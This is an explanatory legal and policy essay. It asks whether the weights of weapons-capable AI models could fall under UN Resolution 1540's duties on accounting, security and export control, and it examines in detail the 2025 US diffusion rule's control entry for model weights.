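# Treating AI model weights as controlled items: accounting, security and export duties on the pattern of Resolution 1540

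## What are model weights, and what does Resolution 1540 require of states?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. With a small amount of code they make up the whole model, and anyone with a copy can run it. United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted on 28 April 2004, obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other private actors. States must also account for, guard and control the export of "related materials", roughly the substances, equipment and technology that could go into such weapons. Leading AI developers now treat their most capable models as able to help a person make a chemical or biological weapon. This raises the question of whether states could put the weights of such a model under the same duties as a dangerous pathogen or a centrifuge part.

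### Weights, copies and hosted access

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a very long calculation. It converts a user's text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a probability for each fragment of text that might come next. The weights are the multipliers. They start out random, and training repeatedly adjusts all of them towards values that predict the training text better. Later rounds of training turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions. Most of the cost of building a model goes into finding the weights. They are stored in ordinary computer files, and the code that runs them is short and largely public.

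A copy of the files is therefore a working model. It gives the same answers as the original, it does not wear out, and its holder can copy it again. Copying also leaves the original in place, so a stocktake that would reveal the theft of a kilogram of plutonium would not reveal that a thief had copied a developer's weights.

Size offers some protection, though less than one might expect. Take a model with one trillion weights (their number is the model's "parameter" count), each of which takes up two bytes. The whole model fills 2 × 10^12 bytes, or about 2 terabytes, which fits on one or two ordinary hard drives. A byte is eight bits, so over a link that carries 10 gigabits per second the transfer takes

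(2 × 10^12 × 8) ÷ 10^10 = 1,600 seconds,

or about 27 minutes. Rounding each weight to half a byte, which costs some quality, brings that below seven minutes. Running the model is harder than moving it, because the weights have to fit into the memory of specialised AI chips, and a thief would have to buy or rent a server or two full of them.

Models whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download are called open-weight models. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and sells or grants only the use of the model. Customers normally use it through hosted access, which means they send text over the internet and the provider's computers run the model and return an answer. The provider can screen requests, refuse them, keep records of them, or close the customer's account. It can't do any of this when someone runs a copy of the model on other machines.

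The *System Card* (2026) from the US company Anthropic reports that two of its products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, share "identical model weights". Fable 5.1 is open to the general public and runs behind extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. All the differences between the two products therefore lie outside the weights. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and the weights retain that training, but anyone who holds them can remove it with further training. Anthropic and OpenAI both use "helpful-only" versions of their own models, without the usual refusals, for testing.

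### The evidence that leading models are weapons-capable

Governments worry about weapons-capable models, which their assessors judge able to give real help in making or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, significant help in producing known chemical or biological weapons. It does not think the model can replace the few world-class specialists a team would need to develop a new one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly treats Astra as "High" in biology and chemistry, the grade for a model that can meaningfully assist novices in creating known threats, but not as "Critical". Astra answered about 56 per cent of 322 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments entirely correctly, while 36 expert virologists had averaged 22 per cent. Anthropic's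 *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* states that Fable 5, an earlier model, could give a malicious actor capabilities that the person could not find anywhere else.

Both companies describe these gradings as precautionary, and the results behind them are mixed. Biology experts who tried to plan attacks with Mythos 5.1 gave its help a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, which corresponds to saving an expert meaningful time. One of three chemistry experts gave it 0. Astra passed OpenAI's thresholds on three of four tests, but it passed one of them only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers. OpenAI also thinks two of the tests may have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between models, and says laboratory studies with real novices could still change its conclusion. Because the companies are assessing their own products, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination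 in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urged Anthropic to work with third parties on independent risk assessments. The gradings concern chemical and biological weapons and are not evidence about nuclear ones.

Anthropic nonetheless rates the risk of catastrophe from known chemical and biological weapons as low, though not negligible, and credits its protections for this: real-time filters, access controls, rewards for people who report ways round the filters, a rapid response to such reports, and security against theft of the weights. Most of these protections work only while Anthropic hosts the model. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" without safeguards. A thief would have the model largely without safeguards, so the low estimate depends in good part on keeping the weights secure.

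### What the resolution obliges states to do

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace. A Chapter VII decision binds every UN member state and overrides their other international obligations. The Council had normally used this power only for a particular war or crisis. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), count Resolution 1540 as only the second time it laid down sweeping general rules, after the counter-terrorism resolution that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001.

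Acting through the Security Council was attractive because treaties take years to negotiate, but it caused some resentment. India asked "who will monitor the monitors?" if fifteen states could legislate for all the rest, and Pakistan feared that the Chapter VII language might justify the use of force. Britain and the United States answered that the resolution was not about enforcement. It does not authorize force, and action against a state that ignored it would require a new Council decision.

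Three treaties already dealt with the weapons: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The resolution doesn't change them, but fills a gap left by both the treaties and the law on terrorism, neither of which dealt adequately with terrorist groups that wanted such weapons. In March 2026 the British diplomat MacNaughtan, in *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, told the Council that the resolution was still the only universal, legally binding instrument that obliges all states to keep these weapons from non-state actors.

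A footnote to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* defines "non-state actor" broadly, as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst point out that this includes ordinary businesses, such as a company that transports chemical weapons without the necessary government authorisation. They also observe that the domestic controls in paragraph 3 go further, covering states and industry as well as terrorist groups. If weights counted as related materials, an AI company would therefore come under those controls even if no one suspected it of wrongdoing.

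Paragraph 1 bars governments from giving any support to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, manufacture, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery, which are missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems specially designed to carry them. Under paragraph 2, governments must also pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors from doing most of the same things, or from attempting, assisting or financing them. Britain relies mainly on its Biological Weapons Act of 1974, its Chemical Weapons Act of 1996 and an anti-terrorism act of 2001, and offenders can go to prison for life.

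Neither paragraph mentions related materials. Someone who made a nerve agent with the help of an AI model would already break a law that paragraph 2 requires, whatever the model's legal status. Only paragraph 3, which contains four duties, could require states to control the weights themselves.

Sub-paragraph (a) requires states to account for related materials and secure them "in production, use, storage or transport". Accounting means keeping a record of what exists and who has it. The 1540 Committee (2020), the Security Council body that oversees the resolution, approved a survey of British law that shows how this works in practice. A company with a licence for the most tightly controlled chemicals must account for its production, use and stocks at each site. A laboratory that holds or uses a listed pathogen or toxin must notify the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

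Sub-paragraph (b) covers physical protection, such as guards, fences and locked rooms. The resolution does not specify what these measures must be, but its preamble mentions two models: the international convention on the physical protection of nuclear material, and a code of conduct on radioactive sources from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects civil nuclear sites.

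Under sub-paragraph (c), states must use border controls and law enforcement to detect and stop illicit trafficking and brokering. A broker arranges a sale between other parties and may never touch the goods. This duty looks the hardest to apply to weights, which can leave a country over a network without passing a customs officer. The officials who work on the resolution know the general problem. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, describes a forum on export controls held in Manila in March 2026. Semiconductors, AI and biotechnology were a central theme, and participants noted that such technologies cross borders by "both tangible and intangible means".

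Sub-paragraph (d) requires states to control exports, transit (goods passing through on their way elsewhere), trans-shipment (goods changing ships or planes on the way) and re-export (goods that the first buyer's country sends on to a third). States must also control funds and services for such trade, including finance and transport, that would contribute to proliferation. They must have end-user controls (checks on who will finally use the item) and punish violations with criminal or civil penalties.

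All four sub-paragraphs call for "appropriate" and "effective" measures, but the resolution defines neither word, so each government makes the first judgement about what is enough. This flexibility lets the same text bind both a nuclear power and a small island state, but it also lets two states guard the same item quite differently while both claim to carry out the resolution.

### The 1540 Committee and its matrix

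Paragraph 4 created a committee of all fifteen Council members to report on how states carry out the resolution. The Council set up this 1540 Committee for no more than two years but has renewed it ever since, and its present mandate runs to the end of November 2032. What's In Blue's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing on the Council's March 2026 meeting, reports that 185 states had by then submitted a first report on their measures and 157 had named an official as point of contact. A Group of Experts does much of the detailed work, though at the time it had six members instead of the intended nine. Its proposals go ahead only if no Committee member objects. Members disagree about how much freedom the group should have. The United States would like less oversight of it, while Russia wants it under the Committee's strict direction.

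The Committee's main tool is the matrix, a long form with one version for each state. The experts fill it in from the state's reports and other official information, and the state comments on it. The Committee then approves the matrix and publishes it if the state consents. In the British matrix of December 2020, the rows cover obligations such as the ban on manufacture or the duty to account for production. Separate columns for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons show whether a law exists and whether there are penalties for breaking it, and the experts cite the statute next to them.

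The 1540 Committee's method page, *1540 Matrices*, lists four possible entries. An "X" means the Committee has found evidence of a relevant measure. A question mark means the laws cited may be incomplete or irrelevant. "NA" means the state has formally declared that it has no such materials or facilities, and a blank means there is too little information to tell. Even the British matrix, which has page after page of Xs, has three question marks for penalties for financing these weapons.

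The Committee uses the matrices chiefly to decide which states need technical help. It denies that they are a record of compliance, though people often describe them that way, and an X in a matrix does not show that a state has met its obligation in full. The Committee is now updating the matrices for a comprehensive review of the resolution, which it must finish by December 2027. It has also published its first reference guide on national export controls, but states do not have to follow it.

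### Control lists and export licences

An export licence, which some countries call a permit, is a government's permission to send a particular item abroad. The exporter typically has to say what the item is, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. Officials can then grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions, and exporting without one is an offence. In Canada, a bureau of the foreign ministry handles the permits, according to Global Affairs Canada's *A Guide to Canada's Export Control List* (2025).

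A control list is a catalogue, usually long and technical, of items that may not leave the country without a licence. The Australian Government's *Defence and Strategic Goods List 2021* (2021) has numbered categories that include computers, telecommunications and information security, sensors and lasers, and aerospace and propulsion. Many entries on such lists are dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. A corrosion-resistant reactor vessel, for example, can be used to make fertiliser ingredients or a chemical weapon. Many governments also have "catch-all" rules, under which even an unlisted item needs a licence if the exporter knows it is going to a weapons programme.

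Some states coordinate their control lists with others. Australia amends its list to follow the export-control groups it belongs to, which include the Australia Group for chemical and biological items, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the Missile Technology Control Regime. These are informal associations of supplier countries that agree on common lists, which each member applies through its own law. Most states were outside these groups when the Council adopted Resolution 1540. Paragraph 3 of the resolution "decides" that states shall have controls, but paragraph 6 only "calls upon" them to develop control lists "when necessary". The lists carry more legal weight than that wording suggests, because the resolution defines related materials as those covered by relevant treaties or arrangements, or included on national control lists.

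## Do weights already count as "related materials"?

Model weights probably don't count as related materials, at least in most countries. The UN Security Council defined the term for the purposes of Resolution 1540 in a footnote. An item must belong to "materials, equipment and technology" and be "covered by relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements, or included on national control lists". It must also be something that "could be used" to design, develop, produce or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. A weapons-capable model meets the "could be used" test almost by definition, and there is a decent case for calling its weights technology. But weights mostly lack a treaty, arrangement or list that covers them.

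### Are weights technology?

Weights are neither a material nor a piece of equipment, so they could count as "related materials" only as technology. The resolution does not define technology, but control lists do. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), which replaced the EU's list of dual-use items in November 2025, defines it as specific information necessary for the development, production or use of goods. This information may consist of blueprints, formulae, algorithms, tables or models, and may be stored on a disk. "Models" here almost certainly means engineering models. But a file of weights is in effect a table of numbers stored on a disk, so its form does not exclude it from the definition.

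The words "specific" and "necessary" are harder to apply to weights. A general-purpose model contains information about poetry, plumbing and virology, and nobody needs its weights to build a fermenter. For most categories of goods, the EU list is narrower still, because it controls only "required" technology, the portion "peculiarly responsible" for the performance that got the goods listed. That description fits a chatbot poorly, but it would fit a small model trained on the confidential operating data of a uranium centrifuge much better.

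Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in a UN journal about the resolution, holds that AI alone is not a specific controlled item and comes under control only when combined with something that is. In Kim's example, an engineer uses ordinary anomaly-detection methods, which have many civilian uses, to write software that spots faults in equipment for producing controlled materials.

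Weights might instead be software, which the lists treat separately. The EU list defines software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can carry out. Weights contain no instructions in the usual sense, because the instructions to multiply are in the code that runs the model. The definition therefore fits the code and weights together better than the weights alone, although one could argue that the weights qualify because they determine nearly everything the program does.

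It would be odd to decide the question on that distinction, because the resolution's footnote does not mention software. If "technology" there had its narrow control-list meaning, the resolution would cover none of the software that supplier countries control for its use in weapons programmes. The word's wider, everyday meaning covers both that software and model weights.

National practice gives this reading some support. In its section on military goods, the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) defines technology as information necessary for goods "or software", and it counts source code as information. A model's code needs its weights to run, but the definition helps only if that software is itself on the military list. The United States went further in January 2025, when it created a control-list entry for weights, ECCN 4E091, in which the E stands for technology.

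### What the supplier regimes list

None of the three weapons treaties mentions model weights. "Arrangements" most naturally means supplier groups such as the Australia Group, along with the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. The EU's list is a convenient place to look because it combines the controls of all these groups with those of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

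The EU's defined terms include robots and "intrusion software" (software designed to get past a computer's defences), but not neural networks, AI models or learned parameters. No regime appears to have an entry for weights, though the EU text lags behind the regimes. According to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), the EU text incorporates the missile regime's list of March 2024, the nuclear suppliers' dual-use list of July 2024 and the Wassenaar lists of December 2024.

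The Wassenaar Arrangement has revised its lists since then, according to its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The Australia Group did the same in Paris in June 2026. The Australia Group chair's statement (2026) presents the changes as part of the group's work on the chemical and biological items already on its lists. Members also discussed AI and "noted both its benefits and risks", but this did not amount to a control.

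Even a new entry for weights might not cover open-weight models. The EU list exempts information "in the public domain", defined as technology or software available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and copyright does not count as a restriction. Weights that anyone may download, run and pass on seem to qualify for the exemption. It is less clear whether weights qualify if the developer's licence forbids some users from having them or limits who may redistribute them, since such terms may go beyond copyright.

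In the nuclear section of the list, the note on technology exempts information in the public domain, but the note on software has no such exemption. Whether published weights with a specifically nuclear purpose are exempt could therefore depend on whether they count as "technology" or "software".

These exemptions have spread beyond Europe. The UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution of 2025 Regarding the Schedule of Goods Subject to Control* (2025) repeats the one for technology almost word for word, along with a companion exemption for basic scientific research. The exemptions also matter for Resolution 1540, because an item that a list exempts is hard to describe as "covered" by an arrangement or "included" on that list. Publishing weights would then normally take them outside the definition of related materials, whatever the model could do.

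### How much does "could be used" let in?

The same footnote shows how loose this test is. Missiles and other means of delivery count only if they are "specially designed" for the weapons. The Council could have required the same of related materials, but chose "could be used" instead. A general-purpose model that its developer treats as weapons-capable therefore passes, because the test does not depend on the model's intended purpose.

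Help with one kind of weapon must be enough to meet the footnote's definition, even though its wording is nuclear, chemical "and" biological weapons. Very few items could serve all three purposes, and paragraph 3 itself uses "or". The evidence on AI models concerns only two of the three, but that does not exclude them.

Retraining makes the test even easier to pass. Kim describes a surveillance model that researchers trained on daytime colour photographs and then adapted to night-time use using only a set of infrared images. A buyer could adapt civilian object-detection software for drones to detect military targets in the same way, without the original training data. Kim concludes that the use an exporter declares on a licence application may not be a reliable guide to risk. The same is true of a language model that its next owner can retrain on laboratory protocols.

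A laptop or a university chemistry textbook also passes the "could be used" test. The test does not separate the strongest models from much weaker ones that can answer some microbiology questions. In practice, the requirement that an item be covered by a treaty, an arrangement or a list limits the definition, because somebody has to have decided that the item deserves control.

### When one state lists weights

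The definition covers items "included on national control lists", and a state can add model weights to its own list without anyone's consent. The United States did so with ECCN 4E091, but the next administration rescinded the rule that introduced it. While such an entry is in force, the weights it names appear to satisfy the whole definition. It is much less clear for which states they count as related materials, because the footnote containing the definition does not specify whose lists count, or how many.

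A broad reading of the words would turn an item on any one state's list into related material everywhere, so a regulation written in Washington or Beijing would oblige every other UN member to guard and license the same item. That reading is hard to reconcile with paragraph 6, which only calls on states to develop lists when necessary. It also conflicts with the WTO chapter *United Nations Security Council resolutions and export controls*, which the UN's Security Council Affairs Division reviewed. The chapter states that neither the resolution nor the 1540 Committee endorses or requires any control list, and that each member may adopt the lists it considers appropriate.

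On a narrower reading, each state's own list determines what that state must control. This is consistent with paragraph 6 but nearly circular, because a government has duties over weights only if it chooses to list them, and it can end those duties by delisting the weights. The Council of the European Union copied the definition into the preamble of *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009) without settling the point.

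The narrower reading seems more likely to be right. Even under that reading, a state that listed weights only to license their export could unexpectedly take on a duty to make its own developers record and guard every copy. An export list mostly covers items that leave the country or reach foreign nationals, but paragraph 3 also requires states to account for related materials at home and protect them physically.

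Critics could object that the United States never listed weights as weapons materials. The law firm Faegre Drinker's note *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* explains that the rule controlled weights to all destinations on "regional stability" grounds and to some on anti-terrorism grounds, neither of which explicitly refers to chemical or biological weapons.

Under the footnote, however, what matters is whether an item is on a list and what it could be used for, not why the government listed it. This is sensible because national lists cover many kinds of goods. The British list, for example, also includes goods usable for torture or capital punishment, and the "could be used" clause keeps most of those outside the scope of Resolution 1540.

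The objection is also factually weak. The White House fact sheet issued with the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), listed the development of weapons of mass destruction first among the dangers of powerful AI in the wrong hands. The press release named chemical and biological weapons, according to Global Relay's *New US framework for AI diffusion*. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which wrote the rule, calls the models "dual-use" in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

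The objection has more force against the entry's criterion for selecting models. The entry used a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations and did not measure what a model could do with a pathogen. Being on the list was therefore no evidence that a particular model could help with a weapon, and someone would still have had to show that it could.

### Is an AI company a "non-State actor"?

The resolution aims to keep weapons from non-state actors. *Domestic Controls* (2024), an issue of the journal *1540 Compass* edited by Francesco Marelli, gives terrorist groups, criminal organisations and private individuals as examples. But the resolution's footnote defines the term as any person or entity not acting under a state's "lawful authority", which is broad enough to cover ordinary businesses, including AI companies.

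A company's status depends on what it is doing, though, because the definition covers only activities "which come within the scope of this resolution". Paragraphs 1 and 2 concern acts such as making or acquiring a nerve agent, not training a language model or selling access to it. A company that knowingly helped a customer make a nerve agent would be acting within that scope, as would one that exported weights without a licence, if the weights were related materials.

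The meaning of "lawful authority" is less clear. A developer with a government licence might be acting under the state's authority, or just acting lawfully as a private business. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst's example of a non-state actor is a firm that moves chemical weapons without the necessary authorisation, which suggests that permission is enough.

This makes little difference for weights. Paragraph 3 requires states to control related materials whoever holds them, so a government laboratory's copy would need protection as much as a company's. Classifying weights as related materials also wouldn't stop governments from funding AI companies or buying from them, because paragraph 1 forbids support only for non-state actors that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

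Kim worries instead that applying the term to AI could shift the resolution's attention from non-state actors to states, as some governments feared when the Council debated the draft in 2004. If a model's declared use means little and its files can cross a border by email, licensing officials have to rely on their judgment of the end user. Governments disagree about which end users are dangerous, beyond well-known terrorist groups. An importing country may therefore take a refusal as a judgment of the country rather than of the company that wanted the software.

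### Routes to clear coverage

The quickest route would be an interpretation by the 1540 Committee. The Committee could revise the matrix or issue guidance to record that it regards the weights of weapons-capable models as "related materials". No state would have to ratify anything, and the Committee could do this during the comprehensive review due by December 2027.

*Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*, the United Nations' summary of the Council's August 2025 briefing, records no proposal to treat weights as related materials. South Korea's delegate came close to inviting one by asking the Committee to consider whether the matrix template, last revised in 2017, still deals adequately with emerging science and technology. Algeria's delegate named AI among the advances that have intensified the threat, and wanted a balance between preventing misuse and protecting peaceful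 uses.

Russia objected at the same meeting to "artificially introducing" topics such as digital development and information security into the Committee's work. It would presumably include model weights among those topics. The United States accused Russia of keeping the Committee's experts away from events on sensitive subjects, including the development of synthetic pathogens, and blamed China for preventing agreement on a programme of work for 2025. The United States and Russia still disagreed about the experts at the March 2026 briefing. A Committee this divided is unlikely to agree on a new reading of "related materials". Even if it did, a government could reply that the Committee, whose job is to report on how states carry out the resolution, has no power to add to their duties.

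A listing by a supplier regime would fit the existing text better, since weights would then literally be "covered by" a multilateral arrangement. The Australia Group is the obvious candidate. It deals with chemical and biological weapons, the two kinds for which there is evidence about AI, and neither Russia nor China belongs to it. The group has 42 member countries plus the EU, and it reports that many non-members also use its lists. Brockmann (2025), in *The Australia Group at 40*, calls the lists "de facto international standards". The Strategist's *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* urges the group to prioritise its discussions of AI.

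Wassenaar has more experience with computers and software, but its main concern is conventional arms, and Russia is a member. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that a Russian veto blocked several additions to the Wassenaar lists, and that a growing number of states and the EU then adopted the controls on their own. Like-minded governments could do the same with weights. The case for counting weights as "related materials" would then depend on the words "national control lists", which again raises the question of whether those governments' entries bind other states.

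Any regime would also need a control-list entry that covers the right models, and earlier attempts are not encouraging. In 2020 the United States put export controls on some software for analysing geospatial images. One criterion was that the software used a deep convolutional neural network, a standard type of image-recognition model, to learn to recognise an object from positive and negative examples. Kim recounts that companies, including ride-hailing services, complained that this criterion merely described how such networks work.

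The regimes also face political objections. At the August 2025 briefing, Pakistan warned them against "cartelization" and becoming exclusive clubs, and China called for a non-discriminatory order with fewer restrictions on peaceful uses in developing countries. An AI entry drafted by the Australia Group would give both countries further grounds for complaint.

A new Council resolution could avoid most of these legal difficulties. In paragraph 11 of Resolution 1540, the Council already said it intended to take "further decisions which may be required". A resolution with its own definition could name weights, specify which models are covered, address publication, and bind every UN member without depending on any existing control list. It would need nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States. It might also revive the resentment that Resolution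 1540 caused in 2004. For now the Australia Group looks like a more practical place to start, although its members have so far agreed only that AI has benefits and risks.

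## How did the 2025 US diffusion rule control weights?

ECCN 4E091, the US control-list entry for model weights, took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It was a small part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the diffusion rule, which dealt mostly with exports of advanced AI chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued it as an "interim final rule", which took legal effect at once while the bureau was still collecting comments. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the controls on weights never operated in practice. They are still worth examining because they show what a state has to decide when it puts weights on a control list.

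The bureau thought the weights were the part of a model most worth controlling, because a rival without them needs thousands of advanced chips and several months to train its own model. It gave the example of a terrorist organisation that might gain "permanent access" to everything the model could do. It thought a single diversion (delivery to someone other than the approved recipient) would be hard to contain, and it wanted to review exports beforehand.

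### What the entry covered

ECCN 4E091 covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations, unless an exclusion applied. Parameters meant every value the model learned in training. The count of operations included initial training and all later training, such as fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), but not collecting and cleaning the data.

A technical note to the entry shows how to do the count. Running one piece of training data forward through a simple model takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find out how each weight should change takes about four more. A model with N weights that trains on D pieces of data therefore uses

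6 × N × D operations.

For a language model, the pieces of data are fragments of text. A model with one trillion weights would reach the threshold after

10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13,

or about 17 trillion fragments. Many large models use only some of their weights on each fragment, and they would need more text to get there.

With this count alone, a developer could have stayed under the threshold through distillation, by training a modest model on the outputs of a much larger one. The bureau therefore required developers to count more operations if more than ten per cent of the training operations used unpublished data from a single other model. The developer then had to add the operations spent on generating that data and, if the other model's weights were closed, those spent on training that model. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, half of them on unpublished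 outputs of its own closed model, which was trained with 9 × 10^25. The total is at least 1.1 × 10^26, so the entry covers the new model, although its own training used only a fifth of the threshold. If several closed models supplied the data, only the one with the most training operations counted.

The bureau set the threshold at 10^26 operations because it thought controls on smaller models would be ineffective. Companies already stored those models' weights all over the world, and foreign developers offered models of similar strength. Government experts expected models above the threshold to make dangerous activities significantly easier for people without specialist training. The bureau promised to consider better measures than training compute as they became available.

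### Who needed a licence

The rule required a licence to export controlled weights to any country, including allies. It also required a licence to send them from one foreign country to another or to give them to a new user within a foreign country.

The bureau would treat an application according to where the end user had its headquarters. It listed the United States and 18 partners: Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, Britain, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. If the end user or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters anywhere else, the application faced a "presumption of denial", so officials would normally refuse it. The Swedish subsidiary of a Polish company would have faced that presumption even though Sweden was on the list. The bureau's explanatory preamble is inconsistent on this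 point, with one passage describing a presumption of denial for every application involving weights and another describing a presumption of approval for the listed destinations. The regulation itself, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), applies the presumption of denial only to end users from outside the list.

A licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization let companies from the 19 listed places receive controlled weights without a licence and keep them in almost any country, provided that the storage site met the rule's security conditions. The exception did not cover sites in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. An American cloud company could therefore have kept a controlled model in its own data centre in Brazil and served Brazilian customers from there. A Brazilian company with an equally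 secure data centre there would have needed a licence, which it was unlikely to get. It could still have used the model through hosted access, on which the rule placed no new restrictions.

The exception required little accounting. A company that used it to export chips had to obtain a signed certificate from the customer and, for very large orders, send it to the bureau. Exporters of weights had to do neither, though they did have to keep records of their use of the exception. The bureau might not have known how many copies of a model American companies held abroad, or where. This is well short of the accounting that Resolution 1540 requires for related materials.

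Another exemption covered staff. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Without an exemption, an American developer could have needed a licence before an Indian or Chinese engineer worked with the weights in its California office. The rule exempted "permanent regular employees" of any nationality at companies headquartered in the listed places. This wording left out visiting researchers and presumably short-term contractors. The exemption spared companies a great deal of licensing but left them to decide which employees could safely have access to the weights.

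The bureau also warned cloud companies about customers who rent chips to train their own models. If an American provider helped train a controlled model for the US subsidiary of, say, an Indian company, it was supposed to treat this as a "red flag" and ask whether the customer meant to send the weights abroad. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. A provider that ignored the red flag might have aided an illegal export.

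### Weights trained abroad

US export law normally applies to American goods and technology. The diffusion rule extended it to weights that foreign companies had trained outside the United States, through a foreign direct product rule. Under such a rule, the United States claims authority over foreign-made items produced with controlled American technology or equipment. The diffusion rule treated the data centre as that equipment, so if it contained advanced chips subject to US export controls, any model above the threshold trained there was subject to them too, wherever its weights were sent.

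Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), an analysis by a US law firm, called the claim's scope "breathtaking". The firm pointed out that most advanced chips depend on American software or technology somewhere in their production, so the claim would have covered nearly all large closed models. It also doubted that the bureau could enforce the claim, because American use of such rules had arguably already exceeded the bureau's ability to enforce them abroad. It was unclear how a foreign developer would learn of the claim, or whether it would comply.

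These doubts seem especially well founded for weights. Chips are physical objects made by a few manufacturers, which the United States can pressure. A finished file of weights in a foreign data centre needs nothing more from an American supplier, and the bureau would probably have learned of an unlicensed transfer only if someone reported it.

### Fine-tuned versions

A closed model covered by the entry stayed covered after fine-tuning, and the extra operations counted toward its total. A closed model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations therefore became controlled if its developer fine-tuned it with another 10^25. For weights made abroad, the bureau added that fine-tuned or quantized versions (those with weights rounded to save space) remained covered.

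The rule was looser for models derived from open-weight models. Someone could download published weights, train them further and keep the result private without it coming under the entry, as long as the additional training stayed within 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the training operations, whichever was higher. The first figure is from the entry itself, but the preamble gives it as 2 × 10^25.

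Take an open-weight model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations. A quarter of that is 2 × 10^25, so the fixed figure of 2.5 × 10^25 is the higher one and sets the limit. A company that adds 2.2 × 10^25 operations ends up with a total of 1.02 × 10^26, which is above the entry's threshold, but the derived model is exempt. If the company adds 3 × 10^25 instead, it exceeds the limit, and the entry controls its private version. For an open-weight model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, the percentage takes over and allows up to 10^26 more. (This takes the 25 per cent as a share of the original model's training, which seems the natural reading, though the note could be clearer.)

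A second 25 per cent limit applied to data-centre operators that the bureau had approved in advance to receive chips in bulk. These operators needed permission to train a controlled model outside the listed places, or for a customer headquartered outside them. They could fine-tune an existing controlled model there if this took no more than 25 per cent of the operations used in the original training, which is 5 × 10^25 operations for a model trained with 2 × 10^26.

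### The exclusions for openness

The entry never controlled published weights. Under US export law, an item is "published" once its owner has made it available to the public without restriction, and most export controls then no longer apply. The bureau followed this general practice but also gave its own reasons for excluding published weights. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open-weight models weaker than the best closed ones. It said open-weight models let small research groups study safety and small companies build products such as translation tools. It concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now" and said the government would keep watching.

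The rule did not prevent publication either. The section on data centres ends with a statement that none of its provisions should be read as preventing the "intentional publication" of weights. A developer that needed a licence to send its model to a company in Poland could therefore have posted the same files on the internet for everyone. Developers would normally have a commercial interest in not doing so, since weights are very expensive to produce, but the rule relied on that interest and added no legal barrier.

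Another exclusion tied the threshold for closed models to the progress of open ones. The bureau argued that nobody would steal a closed model if a better one was available for download, so requiring a licence would burden its developer without any benefit. The entry therefore excluded any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most advanced published model. "Match" meant performing as well overall on widely used benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models.

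Suppose it would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match the best open-weight model. The threshold then rises from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26, so the entry no longer controls a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations but still controls one trained with 4 × 10^26. If someone later publishes an open-weight model that would take 5 × 10^26 to match, the entry stops controlling the second closed model too. Since the bureau did not know of any open-weight model above 10^26 in January 2025, the exclusion probably had no effect at first.

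The calculation assumed the most efficient published training methods, so the number of operations needed to match an open model could be lower than the number its developer had used. A developer therefore could not raise the threshold merely by training wastefully. The bureau also specified that the number should not fall as methods improved. Otherwise, a better algorithm would have reduced the operations needed to match the same open model, and closed models that were no longer controlled would have become controlled again. An exporter could determine whether a model was controlled from any published guidance by the bureau or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or it could ask the bureau for a ruling.

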